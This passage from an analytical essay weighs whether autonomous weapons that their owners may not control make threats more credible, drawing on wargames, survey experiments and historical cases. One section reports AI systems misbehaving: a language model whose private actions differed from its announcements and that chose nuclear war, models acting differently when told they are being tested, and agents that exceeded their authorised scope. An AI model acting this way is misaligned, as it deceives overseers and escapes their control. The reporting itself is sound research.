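How much such a weapon adds to a threat depends on when its owner releases it. Suppose the navy at the reef keeps its craft in port and warns that it will release them, with no means of recall, if the escorts sail. An admiral still has to give the order, and he may balk for the same reasons as before. Being unable to recall the craft makes the order more dangerous to give, so it could even make the threat less believable. If the navy instead releases the craft first, with instructions to attack any warship that enters the area, nobody can cancel the threat when the escorts approach. But the navy has then given up control even before a warship enters the area, so it cannot withdraw the craft if it finds a fault in them or if the two governments settle their dispute the next morning.

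The Japanese soldiers illustrate this cost better than they illustrate deterrence. A threat implies a promise that the harm will not come if the opponent complies. Leys points out that Japan could still offer a believable peace in 1945 because its scattered holdouts were essentially harmless. The submersibles in his ceasefire scenario are dangerous, and an enemy has little reason to stop fighting if the attacks will continue anyway. Leys notes that CODE, an American research programme on drones that can operate when an enemy disrupts their communications, does not aim to produce non-recallable weapons. Limiting fuel or patrol time would reduce the problem, since six hours of uncontrolled danger are easier to wait out than two weeks, but a rival could also wait out the shorter period.

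### Robots on the Korean border

In another of Leys's scenarios, the owner stays in control until the last moment. A congressional report urges the Pentagon to replace American soldiers in the Korean Demilitarized Zone with robotic sentries. South Korea objects. The soldiers could not stop a mass invasion, but if North Korea killed them, an American president would find it very hard politically to stay out of the war. Losing robots would not create the same pressure. South Korea might come to doubt the American commitment and build nuclear weapons or autonomous weapons of its own.

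One way to restore the commitment would be what Leys calls a "doomsday device approach". The United States would program robots already in place to strike North Korean targets if, for instance, a critical mass of North Korean troops crossed the zone. To convince South Korea that Washington would not call the robots off, the software would cut all communication with American commanders when it began the strike. The commitment would be aimed mainly at South Korea, although North Korea would have to believe it too.

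The United States would control the robots until they were triggered, then give up that control. Perimeter instead kept a person in the bunker to make the decision after the explosion. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set the robots off and turn a manageable crisis into a war the United States did not want. An American officer might realise within seconds that it was only an exercise, but would already have lost the link needed to stop the attack.

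North Korea can also work out from the stated trigger what it can do safely. If the robots respond to 10,000 soldiers, a force of 5,000 might cross without setting them off. Under a chance threat, even a small incursion carries some risk. The United States could lower the number, but that would make a false alarm more likely. It could also keep the number secret, but then North Korea would find it harder to know where to stop.

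South Korea would also have reason to worry about the days before an invasion. As long as American officers can communicate with the robots, a nervous American president who sees North Korean troops massing can disarm the robots before the threshold is met. The United States could prevent this by cutting the link earlier, perhaps when it first put the robots in place. But it then could not disarm them if it learned that the troops were only gathering for an exercise.

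## Unpredictable to the enemy or unpredictable to the owner

The robots on the Korean border would deter an invasion only if North Korea could predict what they would do, whereas the patrol craft at the reef are supposed to deter because nobody can predict them. The owner could truthfully call its craft unpredictable for several reasons. It might pick their routes at random, let the software decide how to carry out orders without knowing which manoeuvre it will choose, or doubt that the craft will follow orders at all. The craft might also follow orders perfectly but be commanded by a president who seems unhinged.

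### A patrol chosen by lot

Suppose an intruder can reach the reef by a northern or a southern channel, and the owner has one craft to guard both. If the craft always takes the northern channel, the intruder soon learns to use the southern one and gets through every time. If the owner tosses a coin each night to choose the channel, the intruder's chance of picking the empty one falls from 100 per cent to 50. If a computer makes the random choice instead, the owner may not know where the craft is on a given night, but he has lost no control over it, because he approved both routes beforehand.

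The owner can also choose the odds. Suppose the intruder gains 10 by getting through the northern channel, gains 6 by getting through the southern one, and loses 10 if caught. If a fair coin decides which channel the craft covers each night, an intruder who tries the north breaks even on average. If the craft instead covers the north on five nights in nine and the south on the other four, the intruder loses about 1.1 on average in either channel and does better to stay at home. Knowing these odds doesn't help the intruder, so only the nightly result has to stay secret.

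The owner is content with either result of the coin toss, but the wrong number on Schelling's roulette wheel would start a war that the owner would never have ordered. The patrol deters intruders by making interception more likely, an outcome the owner would gladly choose.

### A leader who seems irrational

In the madman strategy, a leader tries to seem irrational enough to carry out a threat that a sensible person would not. The name goes back to Richard Nixon, who hoped North Vietnam's leaders would believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, even use nuclear weapons. The strategy requires the rival to doubt the leader's judgement, but not the leader's control of the weapons. Leaders with full control of their missiles can use it as well as those without, and can stop more safely if it goes wrong.

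In February 2026 Payne published a simulation of nuclear rivalry that included accidents. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ. The actions of Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements 72 to 75 per cent of the time, but Gemini's matched only half the time. Payne nicknamed Gemini "The Madman", and its private reasoning included the line "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, but it won only four of its twelve games.

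Payne also programmed a small chance that the simulation would replace a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice this way, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a smaller nuclear campaign in the other. The opponent saw only the result, so it had no direct way to tell an accident from a madman's decision. But the difference is large for the side making a threat, because GPT-5.2 got an all-out nuclear war despite choosing a less escalatory action, whereas Gemini could have chosen differently.

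A leader might really lose self-control, as Pauly and McDermott suggest, and that would introduce chance into the confrontation. A better recall link on the weapons would not remove this chance, because it comes from the leader's mind.

### Whether a predictable weapon invites attack

Leys argues that autonomous weapons will always be somewhat unpredictable, because a perfectly predictable one would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon. If he is right, a navy that wants effective craft has to accept some unpredictability, which might make its warning about the craft more believable.

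The argument depends on who can predict the weapon. A craft on a fixed route is vulnerable because the intruder knows the route, and the craft would be no safer if its owner did not know the route. In the two-channel example, the coin toss removes the weakness completely. To this extent, Leys's argument supports tactics that the owner has approved and that surprise the enemy.

Fighting an opponent that adapts is harder, because designers cannot list every good response in advance. Leys points to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. By playing against itself, it developed strategies that experts described as "from an alternate dimension". A navy has some reason to accept not knowing the details of every manoeuvre beforehand, because insisting on approving them all would mean giving up such discoveries. But although AlphaGo's designers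 could not foresee its next move, they could be sure it would be legal.

Owners of much simpler weapons may also not know the details of an attack in advance. Leys mentions the American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it identifies the sonar signature of an enemy ship. The navy that lays it does not know which ship it will attack or when. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) gives this uncertainty as one reason the consequences of autonomous weapons are unpredictable. The CAPTOR can surprise its owner without breaking any limit, as long as it attacks only enemy warships in the area its owner chose.

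An enemy can exploit limits too. If the patrol craft never go more than ten miles from the reef, the rival can wait at eleven, and if they never fire on fishing boats, it can put marines on fishing boats. A craft that might break its rules would make both tricks riskier for the rival. But the owner could get much of the same benefit by keeping the limits secret or moving the boundary every night, while still choosing each boundary itself. An unreliable craft gives the owner no such choice, and it may be most likely to fail when it meets a harmless ship that confuses its software. Scharre lists enemy manipulation among the causes that could turn autonomous weapons on friendly forces, so a rival that learns what confuses the craft could exploit that as well. The need to be adaptable is therefore a poor reason to want a weapon that may break its limits, a possibility that Leys himself treats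 as a danger.

### Why a weapon may do what nobody expected

One cause is that the designers may not know how the weapon's software reaches its conclusions. In an older weapon, a programmer might write a rule such as "engage anything approaching faster than a given speed". The patrol craft's software has instead learned from many thousands of images to tell a frigate from a trawler, and nobody can easily work out its reasons from the numbers inside it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two things people want from military AI: that it does what they expect, and that they can understand why. A system can have one quality without the other. The result of a coin toss is unpredictable even though everybody understands the process, while an opaque classifier with a long record of correct answers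 may be quite predictable in familiar waters. But a navy that does not know the classifier's reasons will struggle to tell when that record will stop being a good guide.

The record may not hold when conditions change. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, conclude that all autonomous systems are vulnerable to data that is incomplete, false, or different from the data used in development. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons with modern AI may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, adds that some of these failures are inevitable but impossible to anticipate, so the navy can be sure that its craft will fail in some way but can't predict how.

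Testing gives the owner limited assurance. If a craft behaves correctly in all 30 of its independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 1,000 correct trials, the upper limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. Both figures assume that the trials resemble what the craft will meet at the reef. A thousand trials in clear weather off the owner's coast may reveal little about how the software will react at dusk to an escort that is jamming its sensors.

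A weapon can also surprise its owner by following its program exactly. Scharre calls automated systems brittle because they do exactly what they are programmed to do and cannot depart from their instructions when the situation no longer fits. If a programmer has told the craft to treat any ship that switches off its transponder as hostile, the craft may attack a merchant ship whose transponder is broken, even though its owner would not want that.

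Opposing systems can interact in surprising ways even when each is simple. Suppose each side's craft answers radio jamming with a signal 10 per cent stronger than the one it received. Each rule looks moderate, but after 25 responses the signal is more than ten times as strong as at the start, and machines could exchange that many in seconds. Leys compares this to flash crashes on Wall Street, which trading programs have reportedly caused by reacting to each other's sales with more selling, faster than people could follow. He expects the uncertainty to persist because armed forces keep replacing their systems, and lessons from how two old ones interacted may not apply to their successors. Spazian and colleagues describe similar feedback loops inside a single force, for example within a swarm, and warn that backup systems meant to reduce the risk can add complexity.

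How the owner enforces a weapon's limits partly determines whether these causes produce a harmless surprise or a serious breach. A craft with six hours of fuel cannot stay under power for a week, whatever mistakes its classifier makes. A fixed ceiling on transmitter power would stop the jamming spiral. But a ban on firing at fishing boats works only if the software recognises them. According to Spazian and colleagues, a weapon's predictability also depends on its surroundings and on how well its operators understand it, so it is not static. The same craft might keep within its limits in open water and break them in a crowded strait.

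### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have recently measured how consistently language models respond to military crises. The models in these studies only answered questions or played games, but armed forces are considering similar systems for planning and advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries making the decisions, and asked each question five times. The models could choose anything from no escalation to nuclear use. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its responses.

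Users can control some of this variation. A language model's temperature setting determines how much randomness goes into its choice of words. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) varied this setting in a 14-day wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.01 lowered the average escalation score by 48 per cent, and the range of scores narrowed from about 1 to 12 to between about 1 and 5. Adding an instruction to think about de-escalation reduced the average by 57 per cent. An owner that can adjust the randomness has something closer to the coin toss than to a weapon out of control.

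However, setting the temperature to zero does not make a model fully predictable. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five earlier models for advice on a crisis over Taiwan. Even at temperature zero, rewording the question without changing its meaning could change the advice, and for most of the models this could cause more variation than random sampling did. In a real crisis, no two reports would be worded exactly alike. But *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, found the models' behaviour somewhat consistent from one move to the next.

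A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of alignment with human values, and every model's average score dropped. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the added sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But a navy that evaluates such a system in an obvious test may measure more caution than the system would show at sea.

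Jensen and colleagues' study shows that an owner might not know what a model will recommend. It does not show whether a model would ignore a firm prohibition. Nobody had told the models to avoid nuclear options, so a model that chose one was not disobeying an order.

Some AI agents exceeded their authority in 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, concluded that the company's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These cases make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a capable system might break limits its developer wanted it to keep. They cannot be used to estimate how often a weapon would do so, because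 a patrol craft has a narrower task than a general-purpose software agent and may have a separate mechanical lock on its missiles. They are also weak evidence about deterrence, since OpenAI was not trying to frighten an opponent and treated the behaviour as a fault.

### The unpredictability a chance threat needs

A threat that leaves something to chance must carry the risk of an outcome that the owner would not order even after the rival had defied the threat. If the patrol craft could block, shadow or jam an escort in a hundred ways but could not fire at it, the rival could not plan for every manoeuvre and might decide that the voyage was not worth the trouble. But its estimate of the chance of war would change little, because the craft could do nothing that the owner was not already willing to do. Only a weapon that may break its owner's limits adds a danger that does not depend on the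 owner's willingness to fight.

The owner might try to create this danger without the craft disobeying, by giving it very loose orders such as "fire on any ship you judge to be hostile". The craft could then start a war while following its written orders. But no admiral would have approved the shot at the time, and nobody could have stopped it, so the rival would face the same danger as from a craft that broke a stricter order. The relevant limits are those the owner would set if it could decide at that moment. Schelling's box also breaks these limits when the wrong number comes up, even though it works as its builder intended.

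The spokesman at the reef therefore has to be careful with the word "unpredictable". If the rival's admirals take him to mean random routes and clever manoeuvres, they will expect a patrol that is harder to evade and may send the escorts anyway.

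## Evidence on whether such threats make rivals back down

According to the earlier calculation, a small chance of war should be enough to keep the escorts away from the reef, but real admirals may reason differently. There is no record of a state using an automated nuclear system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran three survey experiments, two on the British public and one on members of parliament. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

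### The Estonian scenario

The scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin then makes a threat, which comes in three versions.

In the ambiguous version, he warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops and says nothing about nuclear weapons. In the human-controlled version, he threatens to "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses either, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. In the automated version, he makes the same threat and announces that an AI system will launch the weapon by itself if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. The intelligence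 agencies confirm that the system is on.

Members of the public read the ambiguous version first and then one of the other two. Schwartz and Horowitz measured the threat's credibility by asking them how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. To measure its effectiveness, they asked on a seven-point scale whether Britain should join NATO in crossing the line anyway. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

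| | Study 1: 800 citizens, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

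It is debatable whether this scenario made it easy for the threat to work. Britain has a treaty commitment to Estonia and nuclear weapons of its own, and respondents had seen Putin make nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But Russia had a history with Perimeter and had accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, so respondents had some reason to believe it would take extreme risks. Schwartz and Horowitz think these considerations roughly balance. They also acknowledge that the threat could count as deterrence, because NATO has not yet attacked, or as compellence, because complying would mean abandoning a commitment NATO has already made.

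### How the public reacted

Much of the effect in Study 1 came from mentioning nuclear weapons. After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Besides the 12.3-point rise in perceived likelihood, automation increased strong opposition to crossing the line, from 10.9 per cent among those who read the human-controlled version to 20 per cent among those who read the automated one. Between 42 and 47 per cent, depending on the version, still wanted Britain to go ahead. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some of these people felt bound by the commitment to Estonia and that others thought Russia was bluffing.

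They had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushes them close to their limits. If the finding is right, a state that has already decided to make a nuclear threat provokes little extra foreign hostility by automating it, at least in the short term.

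In Study 1, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They thought this wording might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could include an override, so they removed it in Study 2 along with the matching sentence about Putin. The automated threat was still more credible than the human-controlled one. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as in Study 1 but too uncertain to count as a finding. In their August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz reported that credibility rose by over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, a sample size that fits Study 2 better than Study 1.

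The two versions also differed in their trigger. Both included a threat about attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, but the computer would respond to a NATO missile launch or aircraft deployment with no stated limit on where it took place. A respondent could reasonably think this wider trigger made nuclear use more likely, whether a human or a computer controlled the response. Some of the 12 or 13 points may therefore reflect the trigger rather than the loss of human choice.

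### How members of parliament reacted

Surveys of the public matter here partly because voters can make it easier or harder for a leader to back down. Politicians also tend to respond to experiments much as the public does. In Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, the effects on the two groups almost always went in the same direction. But other researchers have found large gaps between politicians and the public in their support for using nuclear weapons, so Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 MPs through the polling company YouGov. Because the sample was small, they showed every MP all three versions, with the two explicit ones in random order, and compared each MP's answers across versions.

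On average, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent after the human-controlled one and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. The last two figures are practically the same. Yet the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of about ten people in a sample of 117. The result is statistically significant, but testing a second group of MPs would be more useful than any further analysis of the first.

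Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs became readier to back down from a threat they found no more believable. One is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They may then have wanted to avoid the worst outcome even though their best guess about its likelihood had not changed. This resembles Payne's idea that an opaque machine should make its owner's enemies hesitate. But it does not follow from the earlier formula, which depends only on the average risk. A target that goes by averages should treat a firm estimate of 39 per cent the same as a range of possibilities that averages 39 per cent. The explanation therefore works only if the MPs disliked uncertainty itself, and the survey did not ask how certain they were.

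The other explanation is that MPs could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. More MPs could then back down even if they didn't believe the risk had risen. This is very close to Johnson's point about loss of face. The explanation fits the results well, but so far it is only a guess about the MPs' thinking.

Even the public's reaction may not have come mainly from believing the threat. In Study 1, higher perceived credibility accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Such estimates are fragile because the experiment randomly assigned the threats but not the beliefs. Much of the effect could instead have come from saving face, dislike of machines or dread.

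### A known system with a stated trigger

The Russian system in these experiments responds automatically to an announced trigger, whereas the spokesman at the reef states no trigger and only hints that his craft might fire without orders.

The experiments only partly support the first of the five steps. They suggest that some people find a nuclear threat more believable when the side making it no longer has to choose to carry it out. They do not compare a weapon under its owner's control with one that may escape it. None of the versions described the system as unreliable, so the experiments could not have shown that unreliability is an advantage.

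Intelligence confirmation also removed the doubt a real government's rival might have about whether the system exists or has been turned on. Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately tested both explicit threats in a strong form and left the effect of doubt to later research. They expect that even partial belief could make a target hesitate. But if respondents thought the claim had only a 50% chance of being true, a simple average would reduce the 12.3-point effect to about six points. Doubt could also strengthen the effect if it frightened people, as the first explanation of the MPs' answers supposes.

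### Fear of accidents

The question about mistakes comes closer to testing a threat that leaves something to chance. Members of the public thought an automated system was considerably more likely than a human-controlled one to launch by accident, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might encourage a target to back down. They had expected the public to be suspicious because of recent computer failures, such as those involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and because of how films portray such machines. MPs' estimates barely differed, at 26.3 per cent for the human-controlled threat and 28.2 per cent for the automated one, possibly because MPs had more faith that a state would test such a system properly before using it.

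But the question was about accidents that happen even if NATO stays out. That is the background risk, meaning the chance of disaster even if the target does as it was told, and backing down does not remove it. The earlier threshold assumed that yielding was perfectly safe. If b is the background risk, yielding is worth −bD and defiance is still worth (1 − r)V − rD, so the target does better to yield when

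(r − b)D > (1 − r)V.

The case for yielding now depends mainly on the difference between the two risks. With the earlier stakes of V = 10 and D = 100, a rise of 12.3 points in r alone would improve that case by about 13.5. If b also rises by 13 points, the improvement shrinks to about 0.5, because the target faces nearly as much additional danger at home as it would if it sailed. On these numbers, the public's fear of accidents would cancel almost all the advantage that automation gives the threat.

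This calculation is rough. People often overstate the likelihood of rare disasters in surveys, and a one-in-four chance of accidental nuclear use looks far too high. Respondents may also have believed that backing down would end the crisis and persuade Russia to switch the system off, so the danger after yielding would at least be brief. That could explain why respondents in Study 1 became more opposed to crossing the line, though they may not have compared the two risks at all. Fear of an accident helps the system's owner only to the extent that the target thinks it can escape the danger by complying.

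The MPs' average estimate of the risk of accidental use under the automated threat was more than two-thirds of their estimate of the risk of nuclear use after NATO had crossed the line. If they meant those figures literally, most of the danger would remain whatever Britain did.

### Nuclear threats in the historical record

Nuclear threats have a longer record than automated ones, but scholars disagree about what it shows. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and states without nuclear weapons about 32 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann, who also studied individual crises, argue that nuclear-armed states did poorly because threats to launch a nuclear attack for offensive purposes "fundamentally lack credibility".

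One of the sceptics' main examples is the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and Pakistan did not keep the territory. The Russian plan in the survey closely resembles Pakistan's, so the scenario was a fair challenge to the view that nuclear threats can help an aggressor.

Kroenig compared crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He argues that a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. The formula for resolve gives the same result. With the earlier stakes, reducing the loss in a war from 100 to 50 raises the risk a state can tolerate from 9.1 to about 16.7 per cent. David Logan, another political scientist, has disputed the evidence that superiority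 brings this advantage.

The two positions could both be right. Nuclear weapons may do little to help a state make demands on most other states, as Sechser and Fuhrmann found, even if the balance of arsenals affected the few crises in which both sides had them. There are so few of these crises that changing a handful of judgements about who won can change the result.

Even deciding which side made the demand can be difficult. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of a single book, Beardsley questions whether some of the book's findings depend on arbitrary decisions, such as which state counts as the "challenger". Beardsley's example is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union looks like the challenger if the story begins with the missiles it sent to Cuba, but the United States does if it begins with the blockade.

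The record is also incomplete, and recoding the cases cannot fix that. Governments choose when to make threats, and they may turn to nuclear ones only in disputes that are already going badly. If a rival quietly gives up a plan because it fears nuclear war, there is no threat to count as a success or failure. Some statistical studies find that nuclear-armed states are less likely to go to war, though Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller have challenged those results using different methods.

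The sceptics' findings offer a rationale for uncontrolled weapons but little reason to expect them to work. If nuclear threats usually fail because nobody believes a leader would carry them out, a device that takes the choice away from the leader addresses that weakness. But leaders could already raise the risk of accidents by putting forces on alert, and nuclear-armed states still did not win more often.

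### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Research on the madman strategy offers a different comparison, because threats from a leader who seems mad and from a weapon that seems unreliable both depend on the target believing in an outcome that a sensible government would avoid.

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), Roseanne McManus argues that the effect of a leader's apparent madness depends on its kind. She distinguishes leaders who weigh consequences normally but have extreme preferences from leaders who do not seem to weigh consequences at all, and madness that seems limited to one dispute from madness that seems part of the leader's character. Using case studies of leaders including Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein, she concludes that extreme preferences about a particular dispute are the most useful in bargaining, while a general reputation for irrationality tends to do harm. In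 *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), she used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and compared how they fared in disputes. Such a reputation generally weakened a leader's ability to deter challenges, though under some conditions it helped once a crisis had begun.

Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge reviewed historical attempts at the strategy in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020) and were more pessimistic. Targets often missed the signal or did not believe it. Those that believed it still had little reason to give in, because a leader who seems mad cannot convincingly promise to behave well afterwards.

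Joshua Schwartz, who later studied automated threats with Horowitz, found somewhat more support for the strategy in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). In five survey experiments, perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign adversaries but reduced their support at home. These results may differ from those of the historical studies partly because a survey can ensure that everyone receives the signal, which real governments cannot do.

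McManus's distinction is the most useful one for the reef. If the rival thinks the patrol craft are dangerous only to warships that approach the reef, it can protect itself by staying away, much as it could satisfy a leader with one extreme demand. If it thinks the craft might attack anything at any time, staying away would not make it safe, just as giving in to one demand would not make it safe from a leader who is irrational about everything. To benefit from the danger, the owner would therefore have to persuade the rival that the craft threaten only warships that approach the reef. The comparison has limits, because a government can take a faulty craft out of service more easily than it can replace its own leader.

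### The missing test of conventional weapons

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people back down more readily from conventional autonomous weapons that may act without orders. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that their results may have some bearing on conventional threats but leave the question to future research. They cite a survey by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, which found that Americans tend to see autonomous weapons as prone to accidents. A spokesman who hinted at poor control would therefore be repeating what many people already believe, but the survey does not show that this belief would make them back down.

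The nuclear results may not apply to the reef. In the survey, the first machine-ordered strike was a nuclear attack, possibly on Britain. A missile from a patrol craft might kill a few dozen sailors, and the two governments would then have to decide whether to go to war. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly write that conventionally armed drones carry much smaller risks than automated nuclear launch. The lower stakes make an attack that no one ordered more believable, but they also give the rival less to fear.

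A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could show naval officers or politicians the same missile-armed patrol craft, and tell one group that its owner can stop an attack at any time, a second that it will always fire on warships within five miles, and a third that it may fire without orders. They could then vary how likely an unordered attack is, and whether staying away makes one less likely. If the third group chose to send escorts less often than the first, mainly when staying away was safe, that would be the first real support for the claim that unpredictability deters. Asking the third group what they would do after an attack might be just as informative, because people who are cautious about an accident beforehand may still want revenge afterward.

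## What an uncontrolled weapon costs its owner

A rival that keeps its escorts in port expects to be safe there. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, treats this assurance that compliance will prevent the harm as half of any threat. The victim must understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will prevent it, so the harm has to appear to depend on what he does. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also lists reassurance among the conditions for deterrence.

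A navy with firm control of its weapons can keep that promise by ordering them to hold fire. The owner at the reef has told reporters that its orders may not reach the patrol craft. One of them might fire on a ferry, or on a naval vessel in the rival's own waters, even when no escort is near the reef.

### Danger that compliance does not remove

Even a small background risk can defeat the threat. By the earlier calculation, the target does better to yield only when (r − b)D is greater than (1 − r)V, where r is the risk if it defies the threat and b is the background risk. With the usual stakes of V = 10 and D = 100, and r at 10 per cent, the target yields when b is zero, because 10 is greater than 9. The threat stops working once b reaches 1 per cent, and at 2 per cent the target does better to defy it, because the left side has fallen to 8.

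The owner could try to compensate by making defiance more dangerous, but a fault that makes a craft more likely to fire on an escort will probably make it more likely to fire on other ships too. If the background risk is always a fraction k of the risk if defied, the threshold becomes V/(V + (1 − k)D). The table gives the results for the same stakes.

| Background risk as a share of the risk if defied | Risk if defied needed to deter | Background risk after the target yields |
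|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 0% |
| One quarter | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| One half | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Three quarters | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Nine tenths | 50% | 45% |

The last column also matters to the owner, which still faces that danger after its threat succeeds. If the owner has the same stakes as the target, a successful threat is worth 10 with no background risk but less than 1 with a background risk of 8.3 per cent. At 21.4 per cent, the owner would have done better to give up the reef, even though its threat worked.

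The owner therefore needs craft that are unreliable only when escorts approach. Engineers who could build such craft would already have most of the control that the spokesman says the navy lacks.

### Risk that accumulates

A dispute over one survey vessel might last two weeks, but an owner that relies on its craft to keep rivals away has to leave them at sea for years. A 1 per cent risk of disaster each year becomes about 18 per cent over 20 years. If the reef is worth 10 and a disaster means a loss of 100, the owner's expected loss exceeds the value of the reef in the eleventh year. Even fairly reliable craft can produce that much risk. If each of a dozen craft has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a war, the combined risk is about 1.2 per cent a year.

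The American Patriot air-defence system shows how rare failures add up. Scharre recounts that Patriot batteries fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and shot down a friendly aircraft in two of them, or 18 per cent. But the failure rate per possible encounter was tiny, because 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties created millions of such encounters.

People were in the loop for both Patriot shootdowns and did not prevent them, but they could stop the system once they realised something was wrong. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. The patrol craft poses a similar risk to its owner, whose supply ships and fishing boats may pass it every day, while the rival's escorts might come twice a year. Unless the software is much better at recognising friends, the first ship that a faulty craft attacks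 is likely to be its owner's.

### A ceasefire the owner cannot keep

The most detailed illustration of failed assurance is Leys's ceasefire scenario. It begins when an American autonomous aircraft identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it. Both machines are destroyed, along with the records that might have explained what happened, and each government blames the other. In the fighting that follows, each side destroys many of the other's communications satellites. Before its satellites are lost, the United States sends a few stealthy submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink any Chinese naval vessel they meet.

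Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. One of the submersibles, which cannot be notified, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Straits of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

The officials say nearly the same thing as the spokesman at the reef, and in their case it is true. Such an admission might make a rival hesitate before a confrontation, but during a ceasefire China learns from it that an agreement signed by the United States cannot protect Chinese ships. China could keep its navy in port until the satellites are working again, but it would then be complying with a blockade that the United States claims to have ended.

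Schelling saw value in an enemy that controls its own forces. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he explains that the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. A government without that authority would have had less to offer in return for peace.

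### A reason for the rival to strike first

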